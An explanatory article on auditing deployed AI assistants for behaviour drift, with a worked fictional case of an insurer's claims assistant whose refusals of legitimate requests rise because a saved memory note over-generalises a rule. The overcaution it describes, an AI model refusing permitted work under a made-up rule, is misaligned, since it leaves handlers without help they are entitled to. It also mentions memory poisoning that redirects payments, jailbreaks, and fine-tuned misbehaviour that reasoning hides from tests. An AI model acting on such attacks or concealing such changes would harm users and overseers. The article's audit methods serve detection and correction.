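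Companies often test a new version on a random share of users before releasing it. CERRE finds it unclear whether the Act treats such a trial as development or deployment when the product is already on the market. For the auditor, the version is in use as soon as it answers its first real customer, so the trigger for a new audit should apply from that day.

A logged note should give the date, the change, the source of the information and the reason for not testing. The auditor should save the supporting records promptly. The amended Act requires vendors to keep technical documentation for 10 years but automatically generated logs for only at least six months, so the logs may be gone after a year.

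### Freeze the system or repair it

If a model's weights, serving system, instructions and memory are all frozen, last year's audit results still apply to the same kinds of input, and a difference in scores is easier to interpret. Freezing also protects customers from updates that go wrong, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did.

But freezing a system also preserves its faults. If OpenAI had frozen everything behind GPT-6 Sol at release, customers would still have the image bug. If someone published a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), a frozen classifier would keep letting it through. A frozen model can also become less accurate as the world changes. In CERRE's hospital example, the update used data from more recent patients and improved predictions for the elderly. A hosted model can't stay frozen indefinitely anyway, because providers retire old snapshots.

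The rules can discourage repairs. If every update requires a full audit, a company has a reason to postpone a security fix or combine it with other changes, which makes the cause of any new fault harder to find. The Act's grace period also gives vendors a reason to leave older designs alone. CERRE recommends that routine updates normally not count as substantial modifications. Its project received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, although CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the content. The Blue Guide similarly treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

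The vendor can install an urgent security fix first and have the auditor repeat part of the audit within a few days. The plan should name who may declare an emergency, because otherwise the vendor could treat every update as one. The vendor should also keep the previous version running in a test environment that customers can't access, so that the auditor can compare the two versions on the same day. If the comparison shows that the fix blocks the attack but also rejects ordinary requests, the vendor can adjust it without reopening the security hole.

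## A complete audit with numbers

An insurer's claims handlers use an AI assistant to check policies, draft letters and open claims. The assistant runs on a pinned version, claims-lm-2026-03-10, which an outside provider hosts, and it saves notes in a memory that all the handlers share. On June 9, 2026, an auditor gave it 500 test cases, every one a request that the insurer wants it to help with. It refused 20. In early November, handlers complain that it turns them away more often. On November 10, the auditor copies the current memory, runs the same 500 cases again and counts 45 refusals. (The insurer, the provider, the model and all their results are fictional. The research cited along the way is real.)

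### Is the rise real?

The refusal rate was 4% in June and is 9% now, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500) ≈ 0.0155

so an approximate 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.55, or 2.0 to 8.0 points. The two-proportion test asks how surprising the difference would be if both runs had the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is 65 refusals in 1,000 answers, or 6.5%, which gives

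z = 0.05 / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.2

A z that far from zero has a probability of about 0.0013.

The size of the smallest rise the test could reliably detect also matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test at the 5% level finds 80% of the time. At a refusal rate of 4%, two runs of 500 cases can reliably detect a rise of about 3.5 points but would often miss a rise of 2 points.

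These calculations treat the two runs as unrelated samples, but the auditor used the same cases both times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question in this situation. The assistant refused 17 cases on both dates. It now refuses 28 that it helped with in June, and helps with 3 that it refused then. If nothing had changed, the 31 cases with different outcomes should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

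z = (28 − 3) / √(28 + 3) ≈ 4.5

The confidence interval also narrows, to between 2.9 and 7.1 points. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found the exact one too cautious, but the choice makes no practical difference with a split of 28 to 3.

The language model that judges whether each answer is help or refusal may have changed since June, which could also produce a false rise. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. The auditor therefore has the judge relabel the saved June answers, and it again counts 20 refusals.

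### The order of the checks

The auditor looks at the identifier and the logs first, then calls the model directly without stored state, then tests the endpoint for change, and compares the memories last. The auditor uses this order partly because reading the logs takes an hour or two, while the memory comparison requires 1,500 answers. Another reason is that the insurer deletes its request logs after 180 days, so the entries from June 9 will be gone on December 6.

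The memory comparison is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows which model is answering. If the model name began pointing to a new snapshot partway through the audit, the change of model might explain a difference between two memories.

**Identifier and logs.** Every day since June, the assistant has requested claims-lm-2026-03-10 and the provider has returned the same name. The system prompt, tool descriptions, temperature and reasoning setting are identical to the June copies. The provider promises in its documentation that the weights for each dated ID are fixed. Based on that promise, the name appears to be pinned.

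**Direct calls.** The auditor sends the 28 newly refused cases through the assistant again and, on the same day, straight to the provider's API with the June prompt and no notes. The repeat run through the assistant is needed because the auditor picked these cases for having been refused. If refusals fell at random on 9% of all cases, the assistant would refuse only two or three of the 28 on a second attempt, so a low number from the direct calls alone would not show that the two routes differ. The assistant refuses 25 again, and the direct calls produce 2 refusals, so something the assistant adds to the request or does to the answer is causing the rise.

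This check comes early because it rules out many possible causes at once. When Anthropic investigated the Claude Code complaints in 2026, it could immediately confirm that its API was unaffected, but the bug that discarded earlier reasoning took over a week to find and confirm. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. Besides running the right version of a program, the auditor therefore has to recreate the conditions in which users saw the fault. For the claims assistant, these include its memory.

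To test whether the endpoint has changed, the auditor collects 24 hourly log-probability readings and compares them with 24 saved in June. A permutation test gives p = 0.38, so there is no sign of a change.

On November 12, the auditor compares three memories by running all 500 cases with each one, in random order and on disposable copies. The model ID and the prompt stay the same throughout.

| Memory | Refusals, of 500 |
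|---|---|
| Empty | 21 |
| Copy from June 9 | 20 |
| Copy from November 10 | 46 |

### Why the results point to memory

*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formal condition for attributing a difference between two runs to one component of the software around a model. The runs must share the task, model, decoding procedure and random seed, and differ only in that component. The auditor's comparison meets this condition except for the seed, which the provider doesn't let customers set. But random variation is small compared with the effect. The November memory produced 45 refusals on one day and 46 two days later.

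In 29 cases, the assistant refuses with the November memory but helps with the June memory, and in 3 cases the reverse happens. The refusal rate is therefore 5.2 points higher with the November memory (95% interval 3.0 to 7.4), which matches the whole rise since June. Something added to the memory since June 9 is causing the extra refusals.

The cause could still be the amount of text in the memory. To control for this, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, compared memories of irrelevant personal preferences with neutral memories of matching format and length. They measured how often agents chose a worse value for a software tool's setting than they did without memory. Across eight models, this happened for 5% to 12% of the critical settings with neutral memories, and for 38% to 83% with memories of personal preferences. The researchers had refined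 the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, but the comparison shows that the content of the memories mattered more than the presence of extra text.

The auditor can get the same control while looking for the note responsible. The assistant has saved 45 notes since June. According to the logs, three of them were in the input for most of the newly refused cases, nearly all of which concern water damage. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies harmful memories by rewriting one at a time to remove the suspected instruction while keeping its harmless facts, then replaying the task from the same point. The auditor rewrites each of the three notes in this way and runs the 500 cases again.

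| Note, before rewriting | Refusals after rewriting it |
|---|---|
| "WARNING: roofing firm under fraud investigation, do not trust its invoices" | 45 |
| "Burst-pipe claims: plumber's report needed before we can help" | 22 |
| "Ask for photos of water damage" | 46 |

The second note accounts for 24 of the 26 extra refusals. Length can't explain the drop, since the rewritten note is about as long as the original. The fraud warning looks much more suspicious but has almost no effect. Pan and colleagues give a similar example, in which an airline-booking agent retrieves a harmless note that scores high on the usual warning signs and a routine-looking one that directs payments to an attacker. The only way to tell which note causes the harm is to replay the task without each note's instruction.

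The log also shows where the note came from. On September 14, a handler wrote that claims for holiday homes can't start until the plumber's report is in, and the assistant saved the rule without the words "holiday homes". Dabas and colleagues saw this kind of loss in memory software, which often stored a preference as a general instruction, without its context.

The insurer should correct the note itself, because adding a line to the system prompt might help less than it expects. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a more decisive description of itself, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the original. A judge scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 before the change, 7.0 after it, and 5.4 once the original description was back but the memories were still in place, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment had only five tasks,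 so the exact share means little.

### What remains unproved about the weights

With the June memory, the assistant refused 20 cases in June and 20 in November. The matching counts don't show that the model is the same. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. But the auditor can work out how large a difference could still exist.

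Eight cases had different outcomes on the two dates, four in each direction. The 90% interval for the difference in refusal rate is therefore ±0.9 points, within the 2-point limit that the insurer and the auditor agreed in June. If the auditor had treated the runs as unrelated samples, the interval would have been ±2.04 points, slightly over the limit. The results are consistent with a weight change that moved the refusal rate by up to about 0.9 points.

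A larger gap becomes visible when the results are arranged by model and memory:

| | June memory | November memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model as served in June | 20 | Not tested |
| Model as served in November | 20 | 46 |

Suppose the provider had updated the weights in August, making the model follow saved notes more strictly. The June model might have ignored the plumber's note that the November model obeys. The auditor would still get the same three results, because neither an empty memory nor the June memory contains the note. Correcting the note would still solve the insurer's problem, but the conclusion that the weights played no part would be false. To fill the empty cell, the auditor needs the June weights, and has only the provider's promise that the pinned ID still leads to them.

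Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would seek more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, the share of acceptable answers was only 1.2 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. The claims assistant reasons before it answers, and the June audit didn't run the 500 cases with reasoning off, so the auditor has no baseline for a new run of that kind. The endpoint test runs with reasoning off, which offers some protection, but Kaplan used LoRA, the kind of fine-tuning such tests are worst at detecting.

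### How other results would change the finding

Suppose the memory comparison had given 45, 44 and 46 refusals, with every other result the same. The assistant would be refusing too often whatever its memory contained, yet the model would behave normally when the auditor called it directly with the same prompt. That would point to a serving fault in the assistant's own software, such as a new filter that replaces some answers with refusals. The auditor would next run the June version of the software beside the current one.

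Suppose the direct calls also go wrong, with 26 refusals out of 28, but the endpoint test still finds nothing. The cause must be behind the provider's API. A safety classifier might react to insurance claims but not to the short test prompt, or the test might have missed a small weight update, so the finding is "undetermined". It stays undetermined if the endpoint test also raises an alarm, because either new weights or a new serving system can cause one.

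If the provider's responses name a different snapshot, the supposedly pinned ID has behaved like a moved alias. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers complain that this happened with a dated name. They say requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 silently went to the May 6 preview, and one of them posts a response that names the newer model. Requests for the May name were later redirected too, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*. To show that the new snapshot caused the refusals, the auditor would need to call the old one, if the provider still serves it, and get about 20 again.

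A different name in the responses wouldn't by itself overturn the memory finding. The original results of 21, 20 and 46 would still show that the note causes the refusals on today's model, but the auditor would have a much stronger reason to wonder whether the old snapshot would have followed the note.

To show in-operation weight change, the auditor needs evidence that use altered the weights, which could come from the provider's training records or the taught-and-withheld experiment. Neither would prove that the update caused the refusals, since a model can learn word pairs from its users and refuse claims for some other reason. To test whether it did, the provider would also have to run the 500 cases on the weights from before the update.

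| Name returned | Direct calls, of 28 | Endpoint test | Empty, June and current memory | Further evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 refusals | No change | 21, 20, 46 | Rewriting one note removes most of the rise | Retained memory |
| Same | 2 refusals | No change | 45, 44, 46 | None | Serving fault in the assistant's software |
| Same | 26 refusals | No change | 45, 44, 46 | None | Undetermined |
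| Same | 26 refusals | Change | 45, 44, 46 | None | Undetermined |
| Different | 26 refusals | Change | 45, 44, 46 | The old snapshot still refuses about 20 | Re-pointed alias |
| Same | 26 refusals | Change | 45, 44, 46 | The log shows a new classifier, and removing it ends the rise | Serving fault at the provider |
| Same | 26 refusals | Change | 45, 44, 46 | Records show training on use, and the earlier weights refuse about 20 | In-operation weight change |

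A missing copy of the June memory would also weaken the finding. With only the figures 21 and 46, the auditor could say that the memory raises refusals today. The date on the plumber's note would suggest that the problem began in September, but the auditor couldn't measure the effect of the older notes.

### The written finding

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit report give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and reservations, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to reach similar conclusions. Reports often leave out the circumstances of the work. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on AI models from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each topic. Limitations averaged 1.30, the auditors' access and resources 0.35, and the way the auditors were chosen and paid 0.15. They also ask for obsolescence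 criteria, the conditions under which a result stops applying. The insurer's auditor writes:

> **Conclusion.** The claims assistant refuses more legitimate requests than it did in June 2026. A note in its shared memory causes most of the increase.
>
> **Object tested.** The auditor tested the insurer's production claims assistant with the system prompt and settings of June 9, reasoning on, and model ID claims-lm-2026-03-10.
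>
> **Dates.** The original audit took place on June 9, 2026, and the new tests ran from November 10 to 13, 2026.
>
> **Access.** The auditor had the model's outputs and log probabilities, and the insurer's request logs, prompts and memory. The auditor did not have the weights or the provider's deployment and training records. The insurer chose and paid the auditor.
>
> **Observed.** Refusals rose from 20 to 45 on the same 500 cases, an increase of 5 percentage points (95% interval from paired cases: 2.9 to 7.1). On November 12, the assistant refused 21 cases with an empty memory, 20 with its June memory and 46 with its current memory. Rewriting a note of September 14 about burst-pipe claims reduced refusals to 22. The model ID in the logs did not change, and a log-probability test detected no change in the endpoint (p = 0.38).
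>
> **Inferred.** The note applies a rule for holiday homes to all burst-pipe claims. The auditor has high assurance that the note causes most of the additional refusals on the model as now served.
>
> **Not excluded.** The weights or the provider's serving system may have changed in ways that these tests cannot detect, including a change that makes the model follow saved notes more strictly. The provider states that the weights are fixed, but the auditor has not verified this. The tests measured only refusals, with reasoning on, and did not cover the accuracy of the assistant's answers.
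>
> **Records.** The auditor has kept the cases, the answers, the judge's labels and both memory copies so that another auditor can repeat the comparison.
>
> **When this finding lapses.** The test results remain a record of the copies tested. They stop describing the live assistant when the insurer corrects the note, when anyone changes the model ID, prompt, tools, filters or reasoning setting, or on January 11, 2027, whichever comes first. The time limit is short because the assistant can still save new notes. After correcting the note, the insurer should have the auditor repeat all water-damage cases and a random sample of the others.
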